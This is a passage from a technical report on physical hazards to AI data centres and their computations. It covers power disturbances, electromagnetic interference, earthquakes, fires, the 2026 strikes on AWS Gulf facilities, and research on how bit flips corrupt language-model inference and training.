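where I is the current, R is the resistance of the power wiring and L is its inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current. If the current rises by 100 amperes in 10 nanoseconds through 5 picohenries, the second term alone is 50 millivolts, about 6% of a 0.8-volt supply. Transistors switch more slowly at lower voltage, so a droop causes the same late signals as heat. Designers place capacitors close to the circuits to supply the extra current, run the chip at a slightly higher voltage than it needs, or briefly stretch the clock.

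A dip in the grid supply (a voltage sag) enters through the power supply unit, whose capacitor can carry the load for a moment. Cheerla and Yogarathnam (2026), in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*, give the hold-up time as

$$t = \frac{C\,(V_0^2 - V_{\min}^2)}{2P}$$

where C is the capacitance, V₀ the starting voltage, V_min the lowest usable voltage and P the power drawn. For example, a 2-millifarad capacitor charged to 400 volts can supply 3 kilowatts for 19 milliseconds before it falls to 320 volts. Measured dropout thresholds for computing equipment cluster around 50 to 70% of normal voltage, depending on how long the dip lasts. When grid planners don't know a site's settings, guidance tells them to assume that it will switch to backup power if voltage stays below 70% for 20 milliseconds.

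The effect of a dip in grid power depends on the backup system. A double-conversion uninterruptible power supply (UPS) always sits between the grid and the computers, so the dip doesn't affect them. A UPS in its more efficient "eco" mode feeds them directly from the grid and takes over within a few milliseconds of detecting a dip. Batteries in the rack can supply power for tens of seconds. Microsoft's GPU fleet in Atlanta has no UPS, so a long enough dip there would stop the job.

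A site can also ride through a dip without its batteries, but it then draws more current to get the same power. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe a 200-megawatt data centre that stayed connected when the voltage at its main switchboard halved. Its current doubled, from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes. Other sites disconnect during much milder dips. One site in Virginia shed about 20% of its load when the voltage fell to 72% of normal and, in a later event, all of it at 75%. Many sites count dips and switch to backup after a set number, so the voltage alone does not predict their response.

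Data centres that switch to backup power to protect their computers can disturb the grid. On 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a power line in northern Virginia out of service, and the grid's protection cleared the fault correctly. According to PJM, the region's grid operator, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power anyway. The drop in load raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, a little less than the two losses combined, and operators took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within limits.

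Regulators now want data centres to tolerate more voltage disturbances. The Texas rule, in force since August 2026, requires large loads to stay connected for half a second at 50 to 80% of normal voltage. A site that switches to backup power after 20 milliseconds would break it. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, has moved more slowly. Its alert of May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, lists seven "essential actions" for grid companies, such as collecting UPS settings and installing fault recorders, but does not require anyone to take them.

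### Lightning, static discharge and geomagnetic storms

A typical lightning stroke carries about 30,000 amperes and reaches its peak within microseconds. It can strike a power line directly, or its changing magnetic field can induce a surge in any nearby loop of cable. The surge may burn out a power supply or network port, or it may disrupt a signal without damaging the hardware. Surge arresters divert the current to ground only when the voltage exceeds a set level. Fibre-optic links help because glass doesn't conduct electricity.

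Static discharge from a person can damage chips. Engineers model a person as a 100-picofarad capacitor. At 2,000 volts, usually too little for the person to feel the spark, it stores 200 nanocoulombs, about a million times the critical charge of the memory cells in IBM's early chips. A discharge through a connector pin can puncture a transistor's insulating layer or weaken it so that it fails months later. Chips therefore have clamping diodes at their pins, and technicians wear grounded wrist straps.

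A geomagnetic storm threatens computers mainly through the grid. When a cloud of magnetised gas from the Sun (a coronal mass ejection) hits the Earth's magnetic field, the field changes over seconds to minutes and induces a voltage along the ground. US grid planners use a reference storm that reaches 8 volts per kilometre, or 800 volts over a 100-kilometre line. The voltage drives a nearly steady current through the line and the grounded transformers at its ends. Transformers are built for alternating current, and the steady current magnetises their cores too strongly for half of every cycle. The transformers then overheat, distort the grid's voltage and draw extra reactive power, which the grid needs to hold its voltage up.

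The geomagnetic storm of March 1989 blacked out Quebec for nine hours. It induced currents in the grid that distorted the voltage and tripped stabilising equipment, and the system collapsed in about 90 seconds. *What Causes Bit Flips In Computer Memory?* (Elder, 2023), a software developer's blog post, wrongly attributes the disruption to charged particles that reached the Earth's surface. For a data centre, such a storm is like any other grid failure, except that it can affect a whole region at once and damage transformers that take months to replace.

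### Electromagnetic interference

Electrical noise can enter a computer along a wire (conducted interference) or through the air (radiated interference). A cable or circuit-board trace acts as an antenna for radiated interference and picks up most when its length is at least a sizeable fraction of the wavelength. At 1 gigahertz the wavelength is 30 centimetres, so a trace of 7 or 8 centimetres picks up the noise efficiently. The noise adds a stray voltage to the signal, and if this is large enough, the receiving circuit reads a 0 as a 1.

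International standards for office and computing equipment set the test level for immunity to radio waves at 3 volts per metre. A transmitter with a simple dipole antenna produces a field of about 7√P/d volts per metre, where P is its power in watts and d is the distance in metres. A 5-watt walkie-talkie can therefore exceed the test level within about 5 metres, which helps explain why valves malfunctioned at the nuclear power plant described earlier.

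Shielding encloses the circuit in metal. An incoming wave sets up currents in the metal, and the field from those currents largely cancels the wave inside. Openings, particularly long slots, weaken this effect, so engineers keep them much shorter than the wavelength. A shield doesn't stop noise carried in on a cable, so engineers add a filter where the cable enters. The filter typically has an inductor that blocks rapid changes in current and a capacitor that diverts them to the case.

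Grounding gives the diverted current a short path away from the circuits and keeps connected equipment at the same voltage. The path has to be short because a metre of ordinary wire has an inductance of about 1 microhenry, which at 100 megahertz opposes current as strongly as a 630-ohm resistor. A long ground wire may therefore make a machine safe to touch but have almost no effect on radio noise.

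Errors on a data link are usually easier to catch than errors in a calculation. The sender attaches a checksum, and if it doesn't match the data on arrival, the receiver requests the data again. Elder found three such errors in about four years on one of his server's solid-state drives, but a single drive is weak evidence of how common they are. He notes that people often blame a loose cable for them.

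### Vibration, sound, dirt and moisture

Hard disks are the parts of a data centre most sensitive to vibration. A disk's read-write head has to follow tracks around 50 nanometres apart, and a shaken disk stops writing until the head is back in position. At the end of 2008, the engineer Brendan Gregg filmed himself shouting at a rack of disks and showed that their response times jumped. Louder sound can cause lasting damage. In September 2016, ING Bank tested the gas fire-extinguishing system at its data centre in Bucharest, and the escaping gas made a noise of more than 130 decibels that damaged dozens of disks. The bank's card payments and online services were down for about ten hours. Solid-state drives have no moving parts and largely avoid the problem, but many operators still keep bulk data on hard disks.

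Vibration and daily heating and cooling rub a connector's contacts together by a few micrometres, which wears through the plating and exposes metal that corrodes. The contact then works most of the time but fails when something moves or warms it. Reseating the connector often fixes the fault temporarily, which makes the cause hard to find. Elder adds that dust or oil on a memory module's pins can have the same effect, and that vibration during manufacture can leave defects in the chip itself.

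In humid air, water can condense on a cold surface and short-circuit it. Even a thin film of water lets metal ions migrate between two conductors until they form a bridge. Some dust also absorbs moisture and becomes conductive. In very dry air, static charge builds up more easily. Dust also clogs heat sinks, and a speck a few micrometres wide can block much of the light in a fibre-optic connector, since the core of a long-distance fibre is only about 9 micrometres across.

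Sulphurous gases from traffic, industry or sewage corrode copper and silver. ASHRAE, the engineering society that publishes the usual guidelines for data-centre air, recommends keeping corrosion on test strips below 30 nanometres a month for copper and 20 for silver. Operators who cool with outside air in polluted places may need chemical filters to meet these limits. Liquid cooling keeps dirty air away from the chips it cools, but the coolant can corrode or clog the metal plates it flows through unless the operator controls its chemistry.

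### Power swings that come from the AI workload

Some of the power disturbances that reach a data centre's equipment come from its own computers. During training, all the GPUs calculate at once, then pause together to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA H100 cuts its power by about 80% within milliseconds when it pauses, so a cluster that draws 35 megawatts would drop to 7. In measurements cited by *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026), the swings repeated at intervals ranging from one second to a few tens of seconds. The facility's draw from the grid changes slightly more slowly than the GPUs' power use, because server power supplies slow the whole facility's ramps to about 50 milliseconds, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam.

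Power swings repeatedly heat and cool electronics, flex mechanical parts and drain batteries. They are most dangerous when they match a natural frequency of connected equipment, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns that they can excite such resonances in rotating machinery. The US utility Southern Company now caps a facility's power oscillations at 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second, and at 2.5 megawatts between 5 and 55. A 28-megawatt swing every second could exceed the first limit.

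*AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts, almost all of whom said the physical stresses were evident. Batteries installed to smooth swings in demand sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks. Cranks broke off small gas engines, and turbines cracked at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and at smaller data centres in the UK. Cooling systems also malfunctioned or wore out early. One interviewee said that demand can spike for a split second to 50% above a facility's design capacity.

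The interviews are good evidence that the problem exists, but not of how common it is. The account of the cracked turbines in Memphis comes from one unnamed person, as does the claim that some sites are running only about 80% of the time. Several of the named experts sell equipment that smooths power. Other reports also suggest that the problem exists. For example, Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) mentions that a site in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI's Stargate project, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of power and cooling equipment, though it does not establish that power swings were to blame. E&E News notes that scientists from NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that such swings could physically damage grid equipment, so the companies had some warning.

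Operators can run useless calculations during the pauses to keep power steady, but this wastes electricity. *EasyRider* instead proposes a power supply for each rack that stores energy and spreads an 80% drop in power over tens of seconds. Without such measures, a training job can wear out the batteries meant to keep it running when grid power dips.

### Sensors as entry elements

A disturbance can cause errors through a sensor even when the computer has no fault. If glare blinds a camera or a nearby hot pipe warms a thermometer, the sensor sends a false reading, which the computer stores and processes correctly. Error-correcting code can't help, because every bit arrives as the sensor sent it. The usual defences are to compare sensors that work on different principles and to reject physically implausible readings, such as a 30-degree rise in room temperature in one second.

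Roffe, Akolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Neutron-Induced, Single-Event Effects on Neuromorphic Event-based Vision Sensor*, tested how radiation affects an event camera. Each pixel in this kind of camera independently reports only changes in brightness, with an ON event when the light gets brighter and an OFF event when it gets dimmer. In November 2019 they placed a 640-by-480-pixel camera in the neutron beam at Los Alamos for two days. They left the lens cap on for some recordings, so any additional events had to come from the beam, and pointed the camera at a moving pendulum for others. They also compared a camera facing the beam with one turned sideways to it.

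The beam produced about three ON events for every OFF event. A typical burst began with 600 to 800 microseconds of ON events, followed by about 10 milliseconds of OFF events. Most bursts were small clusters of pixels, but some were straight streaks up to 300 pixels long. Streaks were five to seven times as common with the camera sideways.

The pattern suggests that the neutrons were acting on the light-sensitive photodiodes. The affected pixels responded as if to a flash of light, in time with the pulses of the beam, whereas flipped bits in the camera's memory would have produced a random mixture of ON and OFF events. Collisions with nuclei, as in other chips, are a much better explanation than the one Roffe and colleagues suggest, which is that neutrons may have decayed into charged particles inside the sensor. Such decay is very unlikely because a free neutron survives for about 15 minutes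 on average and crosses a chip in less than a nanosecond.

With the pendulum in view, the camera recorded 3.355 events from the scene for every event from radiation, and the pendulum's swing remained easy to recognise. Roffe and colleagues conclude that radiation did not affect the calculation of movement, but this seems too strong, because the directions calculated with and without the beam had a correlation of only 0.72. The effect would hardly matter on the ground. If an hour in this beam equals about 100 years of natural exposure, as physicists at Los Alamos told Laird, the same camera would normally record around three million events from the scene for every event from radiation.

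## What do earthquakes, floods, fires and attacks do to a data centre?

Earthquakes, floods, fires and attacks usually stop a data centre by destroying equipment or cutting off power, cooling or network access. The outage can last months, and data with no copy elsewhere may be lost for good. Published accounts of recent incidents describe lost service and lost data, but not wrong output from machines that kept running.

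### From the ground to the rack

Engineers measure earthquake shaking as acceleration, in fractions of gravity (g). A low building naturally sways several times a second, close to the frequencies at which the ground often shakes hardest, so its upper floors shake more violently than the ground. US building rules long assumed that acceleration increases steadily with height, reaching three times the ground acceleration at the roof. Under that assumption, if the ground accelerates at 0.2 g, the upper floor of a two-storey building, halfway to the roof, would accelerate at 0.4 g.

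A free-standing rack that doesn't slide begins to rock when

$$\frac{a}{g} > \frac{b}{2h}$$

where a is the floor's acceleration, b is the width of the rack's base and h is the height of its centre of gravity. For a rack 60 centimetres wide with its centre of gravity 1 metre up, the limit is 0.3 g. In the example above, this rack would stand still on the ground floor and rock on the upper one.

Engineers prevent this by bolting racks to the concrete, often through a raised floor. *Seismic Testing and Analysis of Main Frame Computer Structure* therefore treats a large server and its anchorage as one structure, whose response depends on its weight, natural frequency and centre of gravity. But an anchored rack passes more of the floor's vibration to the servers than a loose rack, which can slide and so limit the force on it.

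Base isolation reduces both problems by putting the building on flexible bearings. The bearings lower its natural frequency to perhaps one sway every two or three seconds, too slow to follow most of the shaking. But the building may then shift by tens of centimetres relative to the ground, so every pipe and cable that enters it needs a flexible section. Isolation also works less well on soft soils that shake slowly.

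Isolators can also go under individual racks. Nealon's *Can computers survive a quake?* (2014) describes how Claudia Marin-Artieda, an earthquake engineer at Howard University, tested this with 40 servers donated by Yahoo Labs. University at Buffalo's *Can a stack of computer servers survive an earthquake?* (2014) reports that a rack stayed upright in a simulation with 80% of the force of the 1994 Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles. The result is encouraging, but one rack is little evidence of how often such racks would fail.

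Manufacturers rate racks for earthquakes by calculation or on a shake table. Chatsworth Products' *Important Infrastructure Considerations* points out that a calculated rating doesn't account for how vibration affects the rack. Chatsworth sells earthquake-resistant racks, so it has an interest in recommending shake-table tests, but its point about calculated ratings is sound. The usual shake-table test, from the telecommunications standard GR-63-CORE, requires the rack to survive without structural damage, but this doesn't guarantee that the servers, pipes and cables in it still work.

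Liquid cooling adds weak points. Some operators immerse servers in tanks of coolant, and in a simulation in Hypertec's *Seismic protection for Immersion Cooling* (2025), the shaken liquid put high pressure on the servers near the bottom. Pipes tend to break where they join something that moves differently, such as a rack or a wall. A broken coolant pipe stops the cooling, and a broken sprinkler pipe soaks the equipment. In the Northridge earthquake, water from broken pipes forced Olive View Hospital to evacuate patients although the building survived.

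A loss of cooling quickly becomes serious. If one of Microsoft's 136-kilowatt racks held 50 litres of coolant and the heat could not escape, the coolant would warm by about 0.7°C a second, or 20°C in half a minute. The machines would have to throttle or shut down almost at once.

An earthquake can also interrupt a data centre's service without damaging the data centre itself. High-voltage substations contain ceramic insulators that break easily, and moving ground can snap buried fibre-optic cables and water mains. Batteries and generators can replace grid power as long as the shaking hasn't toppled the batteries or cut the generators' fuel lines, but they can't restore a broken network link.

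### Fragility and hazard curves

A fragility curve gives the probability of damage at each intensity of shaking. Engineers usually describe it with two numbers:

$$P(\text{failure} \mid a) = \Phi\left[\frac{\ln(a/\theta)}{\beta}\right]$$

Here θ is the acceleration at which half of such facilities would fail, β measures how much they vary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. The calculation also needs a hazard curve, which shows how often the shaking at a site exceeds each intensity.

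A hypothetical data centre has θ = 0.4 g and β = 0.5, where "failure" means that shaking damage stops the whole site. In 10,000 years, ground acceleration there exceeds 0.1 g in 200 earthquakes, 0.2 g in 60, 0.4 g in 15 and 0.8 g in two. Subtracting each count from the one before it gives the number of earthquakes in each range. The failure probabilities below use a typical acceleration from each range.

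| Ground acceleration | Earthquakes per 10,000 years | Probability of failure | Failures per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 g | 140 | 2% | 2.8 |
| 0.2–0.4 g | 45 | 24% | 10.8 |
| 0.4–0.8 g | 13 | 76% | 9.9 |
| Above 0.8 g | 2 | 97% | 1.9 |

The total is 25.4 failures per 10,000 years, or about one every 400 years. Over a 30-year life, the site has a 7% chance of at least one failure. The strongest earthquakes contribute little because they are rare. If better anchoring or isolation doubled θ to 0.8 g, the rate would fall to about 5 failures per 10,000 years.

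*A novel risk assessment approach for data center structures* uses this method to compare conventional and base-isolated versions of a low, rigid building. It simulates many combinations of building and bearing properties, and counts broken anchorages and excessive vibration as failures. The same calculation works for a substation or a fibre route, which may fail more often than the data centre.

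### Water, wind, smoke and heat

Floods and extreme weather act mainly through the equipment that supplies the computers.

| Hazard | What it disables | How |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | Switchgear, batteries, generators and fuel pumps in low rooms | Water short-circuits them |
| Wildfire and smoke | Power lines, air filters | Fire damages lines or utilities switch them off; soot clogs filters and can set off smoke detectors |
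| Wind | Overhead lines, rooftop cooling units | Falling trees and flying debris break them |
| Heatwave | Chillers, transformers | Hot air carries away less heat |
| Drought | Evaporative cooling, some power plants | They run short of water |

Whether a data centre keeps running during a flood can depend on where a single part is installed. When Hurricane Sandy flooded lower Manhattan in 2012, water disabled the fuel pumps in one building's basement. Staff and customers of a data centre in the building carried diesel up 17 floors to keep a generator running.

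A heatwave reduces cooling capacity when demand for cooling is highest. A dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, removes heat in proportion to the temperature difference between its liquid and the outside air. If the liquid is at 50°C, the cooler removes half as much heat on a 40°C day as on a 30°C day. When London reached 40°C in July 2022, cooling failed at Google and Oracle sites, and Google switched off some machines to protect them.

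Cooling can also fail in mild weather. In late 2025, a maintenance mistake shut down the chillers at a CyrusOne data centre used by CME, a large financial exchange, and disrupted trading for 11 hours (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, *Annual outage analysis 2026*, 2026).

Donnellan and colleagues work for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres and surveys their operators. In one of its surveys, only 5% of respondents named weather among the most common causes of their major network outages, compared with 25% for broken lines. The 5% figure probably understates the effect of weather, because a storm that brings down a cable may count as a line break. In another Uptime survey, 45% of operators named power as the main cause of their latest outage with a significant impact.

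### Battery fires and the Daejeon data centre

A damaged or overheated lithium-ion cell can go into thermal runaway, in which its chemical reactions produce heat faster than it can escape. The cell may burn or explode and set off neighbouring cells. Researchers at Texas A&M University (2026) found that data-centre fires also start with electrical faults, failed equipment and human error, and that these causes tend to overlap.

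On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, while its backup batteries were being moved to the basement. The National Information Resources Service (NIRS), which runs the site, had decided to move them after a fire at another Korean data centre in 2022. NIRS had kept the batteries within 60 centimetres of live servers, according to *South Korean data center fire sparks a stark reminder* (Talib, 2025).

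According to Financial News' *BAI* (2026), South Korea's state auditors found that contractors had illegally passed the work to two firms not registered for electrical construction. These firms took the battery racks apart without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cable terminals, and the auditors presume that sparks between two racks started the fire. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that an official at the data centre had refused a fire-safety inspection five months before the fire because the server rooms were a security zone.

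The city's fire headquarters said the first battery caught fire in a fifth-floor server room, according to Asia Business Daily's *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement*. Talib places it in the basement, but the fire headquarters is the better source. Batteries News reports that thick smoke filled the server room 30 seconds after the second spark and that the fire destroyed all 384 battery packs there.

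The automatic gas system went off but had little effect, according to Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored*. Gas systems often work by displacing oxygen, and Talib notes that batteries of this chemistry can keep burning without oxygen from the air. Water would have cooled them, but NIRS asked firefighters to hold back to protect the equipment. The fire burned for about 22 hours.

BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* gives an early official count of 96 core systems affected and 647 services down. The number of disrupted systems later rose to 709. Full recovery took 95 days. NIRS had not set target recovery times and began with the most damaged rooms. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore. The government permanently lost 858 terabytes of data on a shared drive that had no off-site copy. NIRS estimated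 the damage at 59.7 billion won, but an analysis for the auditors that included costs to society estimated it at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million).

An AI developer could lose a model in the same way. The example cluster in the first section keeps its checkpoints in the same hall as its GPUs, so a fire there could destroy the model and every saved copy.

### Are data-centre fires becoming more common?

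The Energy Incident Register, a public list of safety incidents in energy and network infrastructure, recorded 8 data-centre fires and power failures in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 by mid-October 2026, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026). Of 93 incidents since 2010, 52 involved fire or overheating. Batteries and backup power supplies accounted for 22 incidents and generators for 15, but public reports did not identify the equipment in 53.

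These counts are unstable. The register soon grew to 174 incidents, and 78 of the 81 additions dated from before 2024. The additions raised the average for 2010 to 2023 from about three a year to about nine. The increase after 2024 mostly remains, but it looks smaller compared with the earlier years.

Donnellan and colleagues also find that major fires have gradually become more frequent and that lithium-ion batteries are a clear contributor, though they think the growing number of data centres may explain part of the rise. Uptime Institute's *Mitigating lithium-ion fire risks* (2026) reports one example, a fire that began in a battery room at a New Delhi data centre in June 2026. Fire-suppression systems can also cause outages, and the share of outages that operators blamed on them rose by six percentage points in a year, perhaps partly because more systems went off by accident.

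The Daejeon fire and a deadly fire at a telephone exchange in Cairo caused two of the ten most severe outages that Donnellan and colleagues list for 2025. A cooling failure caused the CME outage, and the other seven came from cyberattacks or software and configuration errors. The list covers all kinds of digital services, and the causes of outages at large AI sites are not yet well understood because most of those sites are new.

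### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, shortly after the US-Israeli war on Iran began, objects struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and caused sparks and fire. Amazon had not yet confirmed an attack when 404 Media published *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By 3 March, the company had said that drones hit two of its facilities in the UAE directly and damaged a third, in Bahrain, by striking nearby, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, according to Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026).

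The emergency response added to the outage. Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted* (2026) reports that firefighters cut power to the first site and its generators. Backup power can't keep a data centre running when firefighters need the whole building switched off. AWS also reported structural damage and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

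AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centres meant to back each other up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so many customers' recovery plans failed. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. In April, the loss of a second zone took that whole region offline.

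Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that AWS said on 15 September it could not recover data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere using backups or data they could still reach. AWS was still working to restore the other two UAE zones more than six months after the first strikes.

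The effect of the strikes on AI systems is unclear. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military ran an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

An attacker can also disable a data centre's connections without approaching the building. Undersea and land cables run long distances, which exposes them to sabotage, theft and accidents. Publicly reported outages from damaged or disrupted cables were more than double their long-term average in 2025, according to Donnellan and colleagues, though they don't say how many were deliberate.

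### Lost service and wrong output

None of the accounts of the Daejeon fire or the Gulf strikes describes surviving computers producing wrong results. This is weak evidence that none did, because silent data corruption triggers no alarm and engineers restoring hundreds of systems are unlikely to look for it.

Machines at the edge of a fire may run hot before they shut down, and the heat can bring out defects like those Meta and Google have found in their chips. Smoke residue or water can corrode a connector, causing it to fail weeks later. A sudden loss of power can leave a file half written. Storage checksums would catch many such files, but they would not catch a chip's miscalculation.

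In Donnellan and colleagues' survey, 15% of respondents named data corruption or faulty synchronisation among the most common causes of their major system and software outages. The survey does not link these problems to fires, floods or other physical events.

Recovery can also produce wrong answers on healthy hardware. If an operator restores a database from last week's backup, the system may calculate everything correctly but still give answers that are a week out of date. Similarly, a language model restored from an old checkpoint would lack its latest training.

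Operators could look for damaged chips by running the same test calculations before and after an event and comparing the results bit by bit. The tests would have to cover many kinds of calculation at different temperatures and voltages.

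## What does a hardware error do to a neural network?

A single flipped bit usually has no visible effect on a neural network, because later calculations shrink or discard the error. Most exceptions involve a few bits that control the size of a number, where an error can turn an answer into nonsense or set back a training run.

### Flipping the bits of one weight

Many AI models store their parameters, also called weights, in a 16-bit format named bfloat16. One bit gives the sign (S), eight give the exponent (E), which sets the rough size of the number, and seven give the fraction (F), which fills in the detail. The number they represent is

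$$(-1)^S \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1+\frac{F}{128}\right)$$

For a weight of 0.5, S is 0, E is 126 and F is 0. Single flips change it as follows.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50390625 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

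*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for exponent bits, numbered from 0 to 7. Flipping bit j multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ if the bit was 0, and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. The top bit is 0 in every number between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all weights, so flipping it nearly always makes a weight enormous. A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result). Flips that shrink a weight do much less harm, because they only remove one small contribution from a large sum. A sign flip reverses that one contribution but does not reverse the AI system's goal.

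Float16, another 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits, so the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) reports tests in which language models recovered from flips better in float16 than in bfloat16, and best with integers, which have no exponent.

### How an error spreads or fades in an answer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of perhaps 30 transformer blocks. In each block, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token's vector separately. An output layer gives every possible next token a score, and the software uses the scores to choose a token.

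Choosing a token removes many small errors. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, and the top two tokens score 12 and 9, an error of 0.1 in either score does not change the choice.

Normalisation limits larger errors by rescaling the vector to a standard overall size before each step. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of about 1 and an error turns one of them into a million. Normalisation reduces that entry to 64 and all the others to less than 0.0001. The calculation stays within range, but the vector has lost most of its information about the token.

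The same error does more harm in some parts of a network than in others. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a wrong result in one component changed the model's final output. This generally happened in less than 2% of cases for normalisation, but in more than 18% for the output layer of one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, probably because no later layer could dampen the error.

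Attention limits errors in a different way. It scores each earlier token by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model uses the weights to combine the tokens' value vectors. A wildly wrong score can't push a weight above 1, but it can put nearly all the weight on one irrelevant token.

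The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them. A wrong number there persists until the answer ends. Even so, Huang and colleagues found that flipping a bit in the cache lowered accuracy on school science questions by only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points on average. The effect varied widely between layers. In one model, accuracy was 82.5% with errors in layer 8 but 73.3% with errors in layer 9.

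After the software chooses a wrong token, the model treats it as part of the text and continues from there. If it writes 7 instead of 4 in a sum, the later steps may follow correctly from the 7. Huang and colleagues injected 100 errors at every fourth token of the answer to one maths problem. The errors hardly mattered at most of these tokens, but at two of them up to 10% of the answers were wrong. The researchers suspect that the critical tokens are numbers and other parts of the reasoning, rather than words like "the".

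### Fault injection during inference

Most of this evidence comes from fault injection, in which researchers deliberately introduce errors and compare the output with an error-free run. Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit per run in three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points on any multiple-choice task and 5 on any task that required writing out a solution or code.

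The effect of an error depended on when it occurred and what it corrupted. On multiple-choice questions, the first token usually determines the answer, so errors after it had almost no effect. A wrong weight distorts every token that follows, whereas a wrong intermediate result directly affects only one pass through the model. On a programming test, the models averaged 42.4% without errors, 40.2% with a wrong intermediate result while they processed the question, and 38.2% with a wrong weight.

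The position of the flipped bit mattered most. On yes-or-no questions, one model's accuracy fell to 62.8% when the flip hit the top exponent bit, but stayed at or above 80% when it hit any other bit. Two flips in the same weight did more than twice the damage of one, possibly because a second random flip doubles the chance of hitting the top exponent bit. The same model's average accuracy across all 13 tasks was 65.5% without errors, 64.0% with one flip and 61.9% with two.

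Chai and colleagues flipped bits in the registers that GPU instructions read, which hold memory addresses as well as the model's numbers. They recorded whether each run produced the same output (masked), changed at least one token (a silent error) or crashed. Across six small models, 21.7% of runs with one flip and 85.6% of runs with eight flips ended in a silent error or a crash. If each flip independently had a 21.7% chance of causing either failure, eight flips would cause at least one in 86% of runs, so the flips seem to have acted almost independently.

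Errors in integer instructions, which often calculate addresses, mostly caused crashes. Studies that flip bits only in weights and intermediate results miss most of the crashes. Of the 200 silent errors that Chai and colleagues traced, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses. Flipping the top exponent bit caused a silent error in up to 24% of runs, and flipping the lowest bits did so in less than 1%.

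In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how answers go wrong when many weights have errors. They gave each bit a fixed chance of flipping, from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴. A model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 112 billion bits, so the average number of errors ranges from about 0.1 flips to about 11 million.

Wen and colleagues sorted the corrupted answers into faulty reasoning, switching between languages, stopping too early, and gibberish. Faulty reasoning was the most common type at low error rates, and gibberish was the most common at high ones. In programming tasks, all corrupted answers were gibberish once the rate passed 10⁻⁹, or about 110 flips in a model of that size. They call all four types hallucinations, although the word usually means a fluent but false statement. Their results at the lowest rate are weak evidence, because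 only about one in ten trials would have contained any flips.

They also found that attention and feed-forward weights were more sensitive than the output layer, which seems to contradict Chai and colleagues. One likely reason is that the feed-forward layers hold over 60% of these models' weights and so receive more flips at the same error rate. An individual error in the output layer can still be more harmful than one elsewhere.

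### Why training is different

Each training step begins with a forward pass, the same calculation as in inference. A backward pass then calculates the gradients, and an optimiser uses them, along with running averages of earlier gradients, to change the weights. An error during training can therefore enter the weights and affect every later step and every user of the finished model.

Many small errors disappear. In the example cluster from the first section, four replicas average their gradients, so an error in one replica shrinks to a quarter of its size, and later steps tend to correct what remains. Averaging doesn't help with an error of 10³⁸, because a quarter of that is still enormous. Training software therefore usually clips the gradients, scaling them all down by the same factor when their overall size exceeds a limit. Clipping prevents a huge change to the weights, but the wrong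 gradient then makes up almost the whole update.

Altenbernd and colleagues found that clipping can also fail when the gradient's overall size is infinite. The scaling factor becomes zero, so the software discards every replica's work for that step, and the optimiser changes the weights using only its averages of earlier gradients. Without clipping, one huge gradient can stop training altogether, because the optimiser divides each update by a running average of the gradient's size. Once that average is infinite, the updates are zero.

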